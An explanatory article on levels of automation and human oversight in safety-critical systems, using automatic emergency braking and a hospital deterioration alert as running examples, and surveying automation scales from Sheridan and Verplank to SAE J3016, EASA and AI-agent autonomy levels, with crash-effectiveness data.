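# Degrees of automation and human oversight in safety-critical decision-support systems

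## What does it mean for a machine to inform, advise, decide or act?

A decision-support system gives a person information, a warning or a recommendation, and the person then makes the decision. Hospitals use such systems to spot patients who are getting worse, and pilots, loan officers and police officers use others. Some machines go further and act on their own, as when a car applies its own brakes. A system's degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does and how far it needs a person's consent along the way. Systems range widely, from a display that only shows numbers to a machine that works without any human involvement.

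A system is safety-critical when its failure, or a person's failure to respond to it, can kill or injure someone. People have generally wanted a human close to the controls of such systems. Human oversight means that this person can understand, monitor, correct or stop the system, and actually uses that ability. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers oversight effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) mostly describes cases in which a person was present but had no such effect.

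### A car and a hospital ward

A driver travelling through town at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, looks down at the radio just as the car in front stops. Sensors at the front of the driver's car detect the stationary car, and software calculates the distance and how fast it is shrinking. A tone sounds and a symbol lights up on the dashboard, but the driver does not react. With about a second left before impact, the driver's car brakes by itself.

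Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has three functions, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the May 2024 rule in which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set requirements for the technology. A forward collision warning alerts the driver. If the driver does nothing, a second function applies the brakes. If the driver brakes too gently to avoid the crash, a third adds force. NHTSA's administrator, quoted in FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, called AEB "standard on almost all light-duty vehicles today".

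The other, slower example is software on the general medical wards of Stanford Hospital in California that reads every patient's electronic record every 15 minutes. It combines the latest values of 31 measures into a score between 0 and 100. When a patient's score reaches 65, the staff responsible get a message on their phones. According to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021), the message states a 1 in 5 chance that the patient will need intensive care or a rapid response team (clinicians who come to the bedside in an emergency) within the next 6 to 18 hours.

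In Stanford's workflow, people decide how to respond to an alert. The patient's nurse and a second nurse first look at the patient and judge whether the alert is right. Then the nurse and the doctors meet briefly, in person or by phone, to discuss the likely cause, any changes to the patient's care, and what to do if the patient gets worse. The alert prompts the team to consider preventive steps, but Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) write in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* that "no specific action was required". The medical-records company Epic makes the software, and hundreds of hospitals use the same score.

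Hospitals call such tools early-warning systems. *Automated Features, Algorithms, and Technologies of Electronic Early Warning/Track-and-Trigger Systems* traces the idea to a 1997 paper chart on which nurses scored five vital signs by hand and added up the scores.

Both examples are safety-critical, although one only sends messages. In the United States in 2019, rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people, by NHTSA's count, and 6,272 pedestrians died in traffic. An estimated 15 per cent of avoidable hospital deaths involve a failure to notice or act on a patient's deterioration, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*.

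### Four things a machine may do

A machine can inform a person, recommend an action, select an action, or carry one out. The ward alert mostly informs. If the message had named a treatment ("move this patient to intensive care"), it would have been a recommendation, which the doctor could accept or reject. If the software had booked the intensive-care bed unless somebody objected, it would have selected the action. Software that changed the setting on a drug pump would be carrying out an action. The braking car informs the driver with a tone, then selects braking and brakes, all in a moment.

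This way of cutting up the work goes back to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who distinguish gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Informing covers the first two of these stages. A recommendation reaches into the third, but leaves the choice with a person. Their main point is that designers can automate each stage separately, and to a different level, so "is it automated?" is rarely a question with a yes-or-no answer. (Researchers have built formal scales on this idea.)

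Informing and recommending are hard to separate cleanly. Somebody at Stanford chose 65 as the alert threshold, so a patient who peaks at 64 triggers no message. By the time a nurse receives an alert, the software has already sorted the ward into patients to worry about and patients to leave for later. The EDPS makes the same point about decision support in general, noting that the machine has already taken a series of smaller steps, such as selecting which data count as relevant, before anything reaches the person.

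### Capability is one thing, authority another

In these two examples, the machine with the simpler task has more power to act. The braking system has to recognise that something solid is ahead, estimate when the car will hit it, and brake. It may brake hard without anyone's approval. The ward software uses 31 kinds of clinical measurement to predict how a patient's condition will change over most of a day, a problem on which experienced doctors disagree, but it may only send a message.

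A system's capability is what it is able to work out or do, while its authority is what it may do without a person's agreement. People such as designers, hospital managers and regulators grant authority, and they can grant a lot of it to a simple machine and very little to a sophisticated one. For example, a car's forward collision warning and automatic brake can use the same sensors and produce the same assessment of an obstacle, but NHTSA notes that a warning system alone does not brake the vehicle. Connecting that assessment to the brakes gives the system authority to stop the car without making the assessment any better.

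The brake is given more authority than the alert mostly because there is so little time to act. A distracted driver can't give a useful answer to a request for consent within one second. The choice of action is also much simpler in the car, because braking hard is nearly always right when a crash is imminent, whereas a deteriorating patient might need fluids, antibiotics, a scan, a transfer, or a conversation about whether they want intensive care at all. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its effect on the people who work with the machine, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of acting on a mistake. As the figures below show, the ward software's reliability gives little reason to grant it more authority.

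Designers can give a machine more authority than its reliability justifies, and a machine that people ignore may be reliable enough to have more authority than it does.

### In the loop, on the loop, and override

A person is *in the loop* if nothing happens until that person approves, and *on the loop* if the machine acts and the person may intervene. The Stanford nurse is in the loop because the patient's care stays the same until somebody changes it. The driver of the braking car is nominally on the loop, but a driver who was looking at the radio can hardly supervise the car with one second left.

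To *override* is to cancel or reverse what the other party is doing. People usually mean a person overriding a machine, such as a doctor who dismisses an alert, but a machine can also override a person. This happens in ordinary cars when the driver presses the brake lightly and the car brakes hard, replacing the driver's decision about how much to brake with its own. Few drivers would complain about such a mild override.

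### Misses and false alarms

A system that monitors for hazards can fail by missing a real hazard, so that it neither warns nor acts, or by raising a false alarm, which is a warning when there is no hazard. If the system acts when there is no hazard, the error is called a false activation.

A false activation differs from a false alarm because the system has the authority to act, and its errors affect different people. A false alarm on a hospital ward sends two nurses to the bedside unnecessarily, and after enough false alarms they will learn to stop going. When a lorry's automatic brakes activate falsely on a motorway, they also affect the drivers behind, who have no say in it. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that lorry drivers, commenting on proposed rules for heavy vehicles, described automatic brakes that reacted to the shadow of an overpass or to a guardrail on a bend. In a separate NHTSA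 investigation of certain Freightliner trucks, there were 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road, and some of the trucks came to a full stop in a travel lane.

Three measures describe how often a system errs:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of real hazards that the system catches.
- *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of its alerts that turn out to be right.

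People often confuse these measures, and the Stanford figures show why the difference matters. Before the alert went live, the hospital checked the score against 6,232 hospital stays, of which 152 involved an unplanned move to intensive care or a call to the rapid response team. At the threshold of 65, Holdsworth and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.20 and a positive predictive value of 0.20. Counted by hospital stay, the software caught about 30 of the 152 and missed about 120. It also flagged roughly 120 patients who did not have the predicted event in the 6-to-18-hour window, though some of them may have got worse sooner. The specificity still works out at about 98 per cent, because nearly all the patients were fine and the software flagged very few of them. A tool can therefore have a high specificity even when four out of five of its alerts are wrong.

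Lowering the threshold would catch more of the missed patients but cause more false alarms, and every setting involves this trade-off. Stanford's low sensitivity is not unusual. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* reports that commonly used scores often detect under 25 per cent of events, with wide variation between hospitals.

### Why "a human is involved" says so little

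Organisations that deploy these systems often say that a human is involved. The EDPS warns that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes, and that it should not be used to deflect accountability for what the system does. The phrase can describe a nurse who has most of a shift to think or a driver who has one second, so assessing the claim requires practical questions about how the person is involved.

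Systems differ in when a person sees their output. Stanford used three channels: a silent flag in the list of patients, a banner on the patient's chart, and a phone message that interrupts whatever the recipient is doing. Doctors there move between units all day while nurses mostly stay in one, so a flag on a screen reaches the two groups at different times, if at all. In other fields, a person reviews decisions only after they are made. An office that makes thousands of automated decisions may have staff check a sample of them, but by then a wrong decision may already have caused harm.

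A nurse who gets a warning late is still in the loop, but has far fewer options. Stanford's clinicians asked for a warning at least six hours ahead because they thought anything later would leave too little time for an effective response. Actual lead times can be much shorter. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores across 362,926 patient encounters and found that the Epic score had a median lead time of 1 hour at its high-risk threshold. An older score that staff can calculate without a computer had a median lead time of 8 hours, and the best-performing score had 11.

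A person needs some knowledge of their own to catch a machine's errors, because someone whose only information is the machine's output can do little more than agree with it. A nurse can see that a patient looks wrong or is giving odd answers, and clinicians often pick up such signs before a score moves. Some hospitals act on these observations. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* describes a system in which a nurse's worry is reason enough to call the team. Stanford's designers also hid the score itself from staff and showed them the "1 in 5" instead, because the model was too imprecise for the difference between a 70 and an 85 to mean much, and they feared that doctors would read meaning into it.

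A person overseeing a system nearly always has the formal authority to refuse its output, but may have little freedom to do so in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each received. Advisers could change the category. But the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of questions from above. The EDPS, following work by Sterz and colleagues, holds that oversight needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to use both, and an intention to do the job properly. The Polish advisers were in the loop for every decision and had a means of intervening, but they had little real freedom to use it.

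### Two questions

Two questions run through the whole subject, and people often answer one when somebody has asked the other.

One question is whether fewer people crash, deteriorate or die because the system is there. Only measurement can answer it, and the measurement has to cover the people using the system as well as the machine. Gallo and colleagues found that patients near the alert threshold had fewer emergencies and transfers with the alert in place, without a clear change in deaths. They tested the score, the message and the bedside meeting together, so they could not say which of them helped.

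The other question is who or what made the decision. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers accepted its assessment in 95 per cent of cases, a figure the EDPS cites with some unease. The officers may have checked each case and agreed because the system is usually right, or they may have stopped checking, in which case the software was deciding and the officers were just signing. Several laws impose duties that depend on who or what decided, regardless of how well the system works. Proof that a machine saves lives does not establish who made the decisions, nor does a person's signature on every decision show that anyone is safer.

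## How are degrees of automation classified?

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed the relative strengths of people and machines. Engineers then used such lists to divide work between them. In a typical list, machines are better at quick responses and deductive reasoning, and people are better at judgment and inductive reasoning. The method suits jobs done entirely by a person or entirely by a machine, but it helps little with jobs they do together.

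In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. They were reviewing how operators remotely control an underwater vehicle's arms and sensors while a computer does part of the work. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that the scale was meant to counter a popular notion that systems were either automated or not.

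### Ten levels, from no help to no say

Engineers mostly quote the scale in the wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave it in 2000. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
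6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program finds a reason to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The most important step is from level 5 to level 6. For example, hospital software might be able to request an intensive-care bed. At level 5, it fills in the request and waits for a doctor to click "approve". At level 6, it sends the request after ten minutes unless a doctor cancels it. A doctor who is busy with another patient and never looks at the screen therefore blocks the request at level 5 but allows it at level 6. The doctor's role has changed from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

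At level 7 the doctor also loses the veto. The doctor learns about the request afterwards and can only try to undo it, which is easy with a bed but impossible once a drug is in the patient's blood. From level 7 to level 9 the computer has the same power to act, but the person knows less and less about what it did.

A single number thus covers how many options the person sees, whether the person must consent, and what the person finds out. The levels are also unevenly spaced. Going from 8 to 9 is a much smaller change than going from 5 to 6, so it makes no sense to average levels or to call level 8 twice as automated as level 4.

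The scale also doesn't specify how long the person has to stop an action. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to do so. By 2000, the wording had changed to a restricted time. A veto period of ten minutes and one of half a second both count as level 6, though hardly anyone could veto an action in half a second. Automatic emergency braking, for example, sounds a warning before the car brakes, which looks like level 6, but the driver has so little time to respond that level 7 describes the situation better.

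### Four ratings instead of one

The Stanford ward alert fits the scale even less well. It doesn't list or recommend treatments, so a strict reader would put it at level 1, where the computer gives no help. Yet it constantly scores patients, which no nurse could do by hand for a whole ward. The ten levels describe choosing and acting, and they leave out almost all the work that comes before a choice.

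Parasuraman and colleagues therefore kept the idea of a range from low to high but applied it separately to the four stages of a task. What "high" means depends on the stage:

- In gathering information, a machine at a low level points a sensor where the person wants it. At a middle level it highlights some items, and at a high level it filters, so that the person never sees the rest.
- In analysing information, a low level might be a line on a screen that extends a trend into the future. At a high level the machine merges several variables into one value.
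- In selecting an action, the ten levels above serve as the range.
- In carrying out an action, the level depends on how much of the physical work the machine does in place of a hand or a voice.

The table rates the two running examples in this way. The ratings are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Stage | Automatic emergency braking | Ward alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: sensors watch the road ahead continuously | Medium: software collects the values, but staff take and enter many of them |
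| Analysing information | High: software estimates whether and when a crash will happen | High: software merges 31 measures into one score |
| Selecting an action | High: software chooses to brake, and when | Low: the team chooses what to do for the patient |
| Carrying out an action | High: the car applies the brakes | None: staff do everything |

The alert's "low" rating for selecting an action is the least certain. Stanford's message doesn't specify a treatment, but it triggers a fixed routine of a bedside check and a team meeting. "Low" is right if the action is the treatment, but the rating should be at least medium if the action is checking on the patient immediately, because the software has selected that. The rating therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the task, and the model has no rule for that.

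The braking system's ratings are also open to doubt. The system has only one action to choose from, so some would call its selection trivial rather than highly automated. When the car adds force to the driver's own braking, the two carry out the action together, so "medium" seems fairer. Even the first row is arguable, because the driver can gather the same information by looking through the windscreen.

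Despite these disputes, the four ratings show where the two systems differ, which a single number would hide. The ward alert is about as automated as the brake in its analysis but much less automated in the later stages. A designer could consider whether the alert software should also propose a treatment, and could make that change without altering the other stages.

Parasuraman and colleagues intended designers to apply their criteria iteratively. The designer picks a stage and a tentative level of automation, checks how it would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness, skills and tendency to overtrust the machine, and then lowers the level if the machine is too unreliable or a wrong action would be too harmful. The procedure usually yields a range of acceptable levels, from which the designer chooses.

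More recent work supports mixing levels. *Designing by Degree*, a conference paper on uncrewed naval vessels, takes an eight-level scale from NASA and marks whether the person is in, on or out of the loop at each level. The researchers showed experts three designs. In the first, the crew delegated tasks at the same level throughout. In the second, they delegated whole goals, and in the third, the level varied from stage to stage. The experts judged that the mixed design best matched operational, regulatory and technical reality. This finding is expert opinion, not a measurement of how crews perform with the designs.

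### SAE's levels of driving automation

Today, "level 3" usually refers to a different scale, the one used for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, defines this scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. Its levels concern the *dynamic driving task*, which includes steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. The table combines SAE's names for the levels with the plain-language chart in SAE Update's *Driver distraction a major concern in semi-automated driving* (2022).

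| Level | What the feature does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Warns, or helps for a moment | Drives | Blind spot warning |
| 1: Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front |
| 2: Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and supervises constantly | Lane centring together with adaptive cruise control |
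| 3: Conditional driving automation | Drives, under limited conditions | Takes over when the feature requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |
| 4: High driving automation | Drives, under limited conditions | Need not take over | Local driverless taxi |
| 5: Full driving automation | Drives everywhere, in all conditions | Need not take over | A driverless car without limits on where it goes |

The main divide is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2 the person is driving, even when they are not steering or using the pedals. From level 3 the car drives while the feature is on. Level 3 is awkward because the person may stop driving but must be ready to take over. The international edition of the standard, also titled *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, includes a sequence in which the person fails to take over and the car falls back on a response such as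 stopping in its lane. Sheridan later co-wrote a critique of level 3 with options for improving its definition.

A level applies to a feature that is switched on rather than to a car, so the same car may be at level 2 on a motorway and at level 0 ten minutes later in town. The level also describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever the person actually does, so it does not show whether anyone is supervising the car. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver and is neglecting it.

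SAE first issued the standard in 2014 and has revised it three times, most recently in April 2021. By the second revision, in 2018, it had tripled in length, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2020), though the structure of the levels had barely changed. More change is likely, since the technically equivalent international edition is catalogued as "to be revised".

### Why emergency braking ranks high on one scale and at zero on the other

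SAE's chart lists automatic emergency braking as an example of level 0, but the text of the standard excludes it from the classification altogether, along with warnings and electronic stability control. SAE counts a system as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task "on a sustained basis", meaning continuously. Emergency braking intervenes only for a moment, so the person remains the driver throughout.

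The same brake rates "high" at all four stages in the earlier table. Both ratings are correct because the scales cover different periods. SAE's levels describe who is driving over a stretch of road, which one second of braking does not change. The four-stage model can be applied to that second alone, in which the system senses, analyses, decides and acts, even if the driver is looking at the radio.

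SAE's levels give the wrong order if people read them as a scale of how much a machine may do without consent. Lane centring ranks above emergency braking, but a driver using lane centring has to supervise it constantly, whereas emergency braking is meant to act when the driver has failed to.

The level numbers do not rank safety either. According to the article beside the chart in SAE Update, studies by its author's organisation had found no benefit from level 2 features beyond that of emergency braking and the other crash-avoidance features in the same cars. In that 2022 evidence, the measurable gains came from level 0 features. *Automated driving*, an early SAE summary, called the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal", so a higher number does not by itself mean a better car.

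In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that SAE's scale excludes systems that take over the brakes or the steering in an emergency, even though SAE's own definition of driving includes both. They wonder how well such a simplification can guide design and regulation. The exclusion does, however, prevent a manufacturer from calling an ordinary car "automated" just because it has emergency braking. A regulator who wants to cover every machine that can take control from a driver needs another definition.

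### Medicine, aviation and AI agents

Other fields have written scales for their own purposes. The American Medical Association classifies software by how much of a doctor's work it does, because the classes are part of the code set that US doctors use for billing. In the version that took effect in 2023, software is *assistive* if it detects relevant data without analysing them, *augmentative* if it analyses or quantifies data to produce something clinically meaningful, and *autonomous* if it interprets data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time.

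The ward alert is probably augmentative, since it quantifies a risk that clinicians interpret. The association uses "autonomous" in an unusual sense that includes software that cannot itself do anything to a patient. In the lowest of the three autonomous grades, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a doctor must still act on them. In the highest grade, the software starts treatment, and a doctor has to step in to contest it. Software that only proposes a diagnosis would be at about level 4 on the ten-level scale.

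The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a scale much closer to the four-stage model. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, a level 1A system helps a person gather and analyse information, and a level 1B system helps the person decide. At level 2 the machine also carries out actions. The person directs it at 2A, and at 2B shares the work with it and has partial authority over the result. At level 3A the machine decides and acts, and a person steps in only when alerted. At 3B nobody supervises it. The ward alert would be at 1A. An emergency brake would be near the top, although EASA wrote the scale for aircraft and air traffic, not cars.

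AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out multi-step tasks using other software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades them by the role left to the user. When an agent arranges a trip, for example, an *operator* picks the flight and has the agent fill in the form. A *collaborator* works on the same plan as the agent, and either can take over a step. A *consultant* answers questions about preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck or about to do something risky, such as paying. An *observer* can read the log and switch the agent off.

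Approval appears halfway up Sheridan and Verplank's scale but at level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents. The older scale describes a single action, so a person who must approve that action has full control over it. An agent may take a hundred steps and ask for approval of only three, so the approver never sees the other 97. Feng and colleagues also let the designer choose the level regardless of the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can be set to the lowest level of autonomy, with the user as its operator.

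The same level can mean different things on these scales. "Level 2" means supervised driving on SAE's scale, human-machine teaming on EASA's, and a user acting as a collaborator on the scale by Feng and colleagues. A level is informative only alongside the name of its scale and the task it describes.

### Do levels help anyone design a machine?

Sheridan's book says of the ten levels that guidance for design "was never intended in the original paper". In 2000 he remarked that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than he expected, a comment that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes in a critique hosted by STS Roundtable. Shneiderman argues that a single scale from manual to automatic makes full automation look like the goal and implies that the person must lose whatever control the machine gains. The article *Ensuring human control over AI infused systems*, published by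 the National Academies, gives automated parking as a counterexample, since the car does the manoeuvre but the driver still chooses whether to use the feature.

*Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018), by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, raises a deeper objection, that levels describe who does what, when the hard part of design is how the parties depend on each other. The ward alert's score, for example, relies on nurses to measure breathing and blood pressure and to enter the values promptly. A worried nurse may measure more often, which gives the software fresher data, and an alert may prompt another set of measurements. A rating of "medium, high, low, none" includes none of this, so two hospitals could have identical ratings while one has current data and the other has data from six hours ago.

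Their alternative, *coactive design*, starts with a table of the task's smallest parts. For each part, the designer asks whether the person or the machine can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, can only contribute, or cannot do it at all. The designer then asks whether the other party could help. Where help is necessary or useful, the design must let each party see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. For the ward alert, this might lead a designer to show when each value was last measured, or to let a nurse enter a concern that the score cannot capture, neither of which a level of automation would suggest.

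This method takes far longer than assigning four ratings, because it requires a table of every small part of a task with every possible combination of helpers. It also produces no short label that a regulator or buyer could use to compare two products.

David Kaber, an engineer who had spent years developing levels of automation, raised doubts about them in a paper that opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. The other contributors to the issue replied to him. According to a summary by EE World Online, the criticisms he reviewed included that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes" and do not address the right design question. He also accepted that experiments on particular levels had given inconsistent results.

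In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) proposes making the levels more detailed by describing how well people perform at each one, how hard they work and how much they notice, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. He tried this on SAE's scale, and his version of level 3 gave the person more to do in navigating, monitoring and intervening than SAE's does.

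Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms in nuclear plants, think that classifying automation in more detail will not make it a reliable predictor of how people perform. Onnasch and colleagues had pooled 18 experiments in 2014 to show that the degree of automation predicts performance, but only four used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, and listed the correlations between the degree of automation and each outcome. Twelve of the 15 correlations were zero. Among the other three, performance fell with more automation in one study and rose in another.

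This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict from a level alone how a pilot or nurse will cope, but it is weaker evidence that levels have no effect. The ranking method counts two conditions as tied unless the difference is statistically significant, so a small experiment can easily produce a zero. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the method. The experiments do establish that the prediction remains unproven for experts in complex jobs, where mistakes can be fatal.

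Some practitioners have also found levels of automation unhelpful. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had written rigid levels into their cockpit policies. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, and these could not be ranked from low to high. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

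Christopher Wickens, one of the three who devised the four-stage model, defended it in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that both simplifying the model and elaborating it can meet some of Kaber's concerns. He uses a combined *degree of automation*, which rises when a machine does more within a stage or moves on to a later one. The degree is meant to indicate a trade-off in which more automation helps more while it works and causes more trouble when it fails. Slides hosted by NASA simplify the model by reducing the four stages to two, "what's going on" and "what do we do?".

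Wickens's defence justifies a modest use of levels. The airlines had difficulty with a single scale, and rating each stage separately avoids part of that difficulty. A designer who is about to let a machine act, where it previously only advised, gets a useful warning to plan for its failures. But the trade-off gives only the direction of an effect, not its size, so a hospital cannot use it to work out how many errors its nurses will miss. It also rests on the same body of experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning criticise. And it does not answer Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, because adding up stages still leaves out how the nurse and the software affect each other.

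In his 2019 slides, Kaber suggests using the rival methods at different times. A team would use levels at the start of a project, when deciding roughly what the person and the machine will each do, and coactive design from the detailed design stage through testing and operation. He reports no trial of this proposal, but it gives levels a suitable use, since people can use them to describe a machine's role briefly and to notice when somebody proposes to enlarge it. In his own contribution to the special issue, Sheridan expected even less from theory. He thought the design of large systems would remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

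## How does automatic emergency braking work, and how many crashes does it prevent?

Automatic emergency braking senses what is ahead, classifies it, estimates the time left before a collision, warns the driver and, if the danger remains, brakes. In the largest US study so far, cars with the system ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without it. The evidence on pedestrian crashes is weaker, and the two main estimates differ by a factor of three.

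### From sensor to brake

Automatic emergency braking systems detect what is ahead with a camera, a radar, or both. Radar measures distance and closing speed directly and needs no light, while a camera is better for identifying objects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, drove eight small SUVs at a pedestrian mannequin in full darkness. According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), the only car that relied on radar alone did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but it was the worst of the eight in daylight. The two best performers at night combined a camera with radar. Two cars with only cameras did about as well as three others that had both, so sensor type is a poor guide to how good a system is.

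The software then classifies the object as a vehicle, a person or something harmless. A mistake at this stage can make the car brake unnecessarily or fail to brake for a person. For example, a steel plate over roadworks can give a strong radar echo, and a person in unusual clothing may not match the shapes that the software recognises as people.

The software then calculates the *time to collision*, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary van 40 metres away has a time to collision of 2 seconds. This holds only if neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction, so the software keeps recalculating it. The car warns the driver when the time to collision falls below one threshold and brakes when it falls below a lower one.

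*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring club AAA, reports night tests in which a Toyota Camry drove at 40 km/h towards a mannequin crossing the road. On average, the car warned the driver 2.0 seconds before it would have hit the mannequin, at a distance of 22 metres, and braked 1.2 seconds before, at 13 metres. It never came closer to the mannequin than 1.4 metres.

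That leaves the driver 0.8 seconds to react between the warning and the automatic braking. In the US regulatory tests set out in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the simulated driver presses the brake pedal one second after the warning. The Camry would start braking before a driver with that reaction time pressed the pedal.

Carmakers set the thresholds differently. In the same AAA test, a Tesla Model 3 warned earlier than the Camry, about 2.3 seconds before impact, but braked only 0.4 seconds before impact, about 3 metres away. It still missed the mannequin in four runs out of five, by less than half a metre. AAA's drivers lifted off the accelerator after each warning, which slows an electric car noticeably, so the Tesla was probably moving more slowly by the time it braked.

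### How early the brakes must come on

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres every second. On a dry road, good brakes can slow it by about 9 m/s², which means that they take 9 metres per second off its speed every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration:

27.8² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 43 metres

At its original speed, the car would cover those 43 metres in about 1.5 seconds, so to avoid hitting a stationary car it must start braking when the time to collision is still 1.5 seconds. Stopping takes about 3 seconds because the car slows down as it brakes.

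The same arithmetic gives the figures below for other speeds. These figures leave out the fraction of a second that brakes take to reach full force. The wet-road column assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s².

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry road | Latest time to start, dry road | Latest time to start, wet road | Impact speed if braking starts 0.5 s too late, dry road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 7 m | 0.6 s | 1.1 s | 36 km/h |
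| 50 km/h | 11 m | 0.8 s | 1.4 s | 40 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 27 m | 1.2 s | 2.2 s | 51 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 1.5 s | 2.8 s | 57 km/h |

One of AAA's night runs had similar figures. A Honda Accord travelling at 40 km/h started braking with 0.53 seconds left, slightly too late to avoid a collision, and hit the mannequin at 17.5 km/h.

At high speed, braking can make a crash much less severe even when it starts too late to prevent it. A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes half a second too late to stop in time hits the obstacle at 57 km/h, with about a third of the energy it would have had without braking. The people inside may avoid injuries that would have put them in hospital.

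### Why the car doesn't just brake earlier

A car that brakes earlier has more room to stop, but it also has to predict further ahead, so more of its predictions will be wrong. Many situations that look like a crash 3 seconds beforehand resolve themselves because somebody turns off, speeds up or changes lane, but far fewer do so with half a second left.

A driver approaching a slow lorry on a motorway may intend to overtake at the last moment. Moving 2 metres sideways in a brisk swerve, at 5 m/s², takes about 0.9 seconds. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the car needs only 0.8 seconds to brake, so it can wait until the driver no longer has time to swerve. If the obstacle is stationary and the car is travelling at 100 km/h, it has to brake with 1.5 seconds left, while the driver could still steer around the obstacle. If the driver was about to do so, braking would be a false activation. This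 is partly why automatic braking is difficult at high speed, however good the sensors are.

Pedestrians are even harder to predict. A person crossing the road at 5 km/h covers 1.4 metres a second. If they are on course to be hit by the middle of the bumper, a car travelling at 40 km/h must start braking when they are 0.9 metres from the middle of the car's path to stop in time. By then they are stepping in front of the car. At 60 km/h, it must start when they are 1.3 metres away, which is still outside the path of a car 1.8 metres wide. A pedestrian who is about to stop and let the car pass can look much the same.

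Setting the brake's threshold therefore involves the same trade-off between missed events and false alarms as setting Stanford's ward alert at 65, though better sensors and software can reduce both for the brake.

### Half as many rear-end crashes

The best evidence on rear-end crashes comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. The non-profit MITRE runs the partnership and analyses the data. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these to police crash reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million of the vehicles in crashes. About 2.1 million were in crashes relevant to one of the five features studied, which included lane-keeping systems. The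 estimate for emergency braking is based on about 583,000 vehicles that struck the one in front.

Cars with the system had 49.1 per cent fewer of these crashes (95 per cent confidence interval 48.5 to 49.7). The reduction was 55.3 per cent for crashes with a moderate or worse injury, and 41.8 per cent (36.2 to 46.9) for crashes in which somebody was seriously hurt or killed.

PARTS suggests that the worst crashes often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not built to handle. MITRE also tried to estimate the effect on deaths alone, but there were too few fatal crashes for a stable result. The finding that the systems halve crashes therefore can't be applied to deaths.

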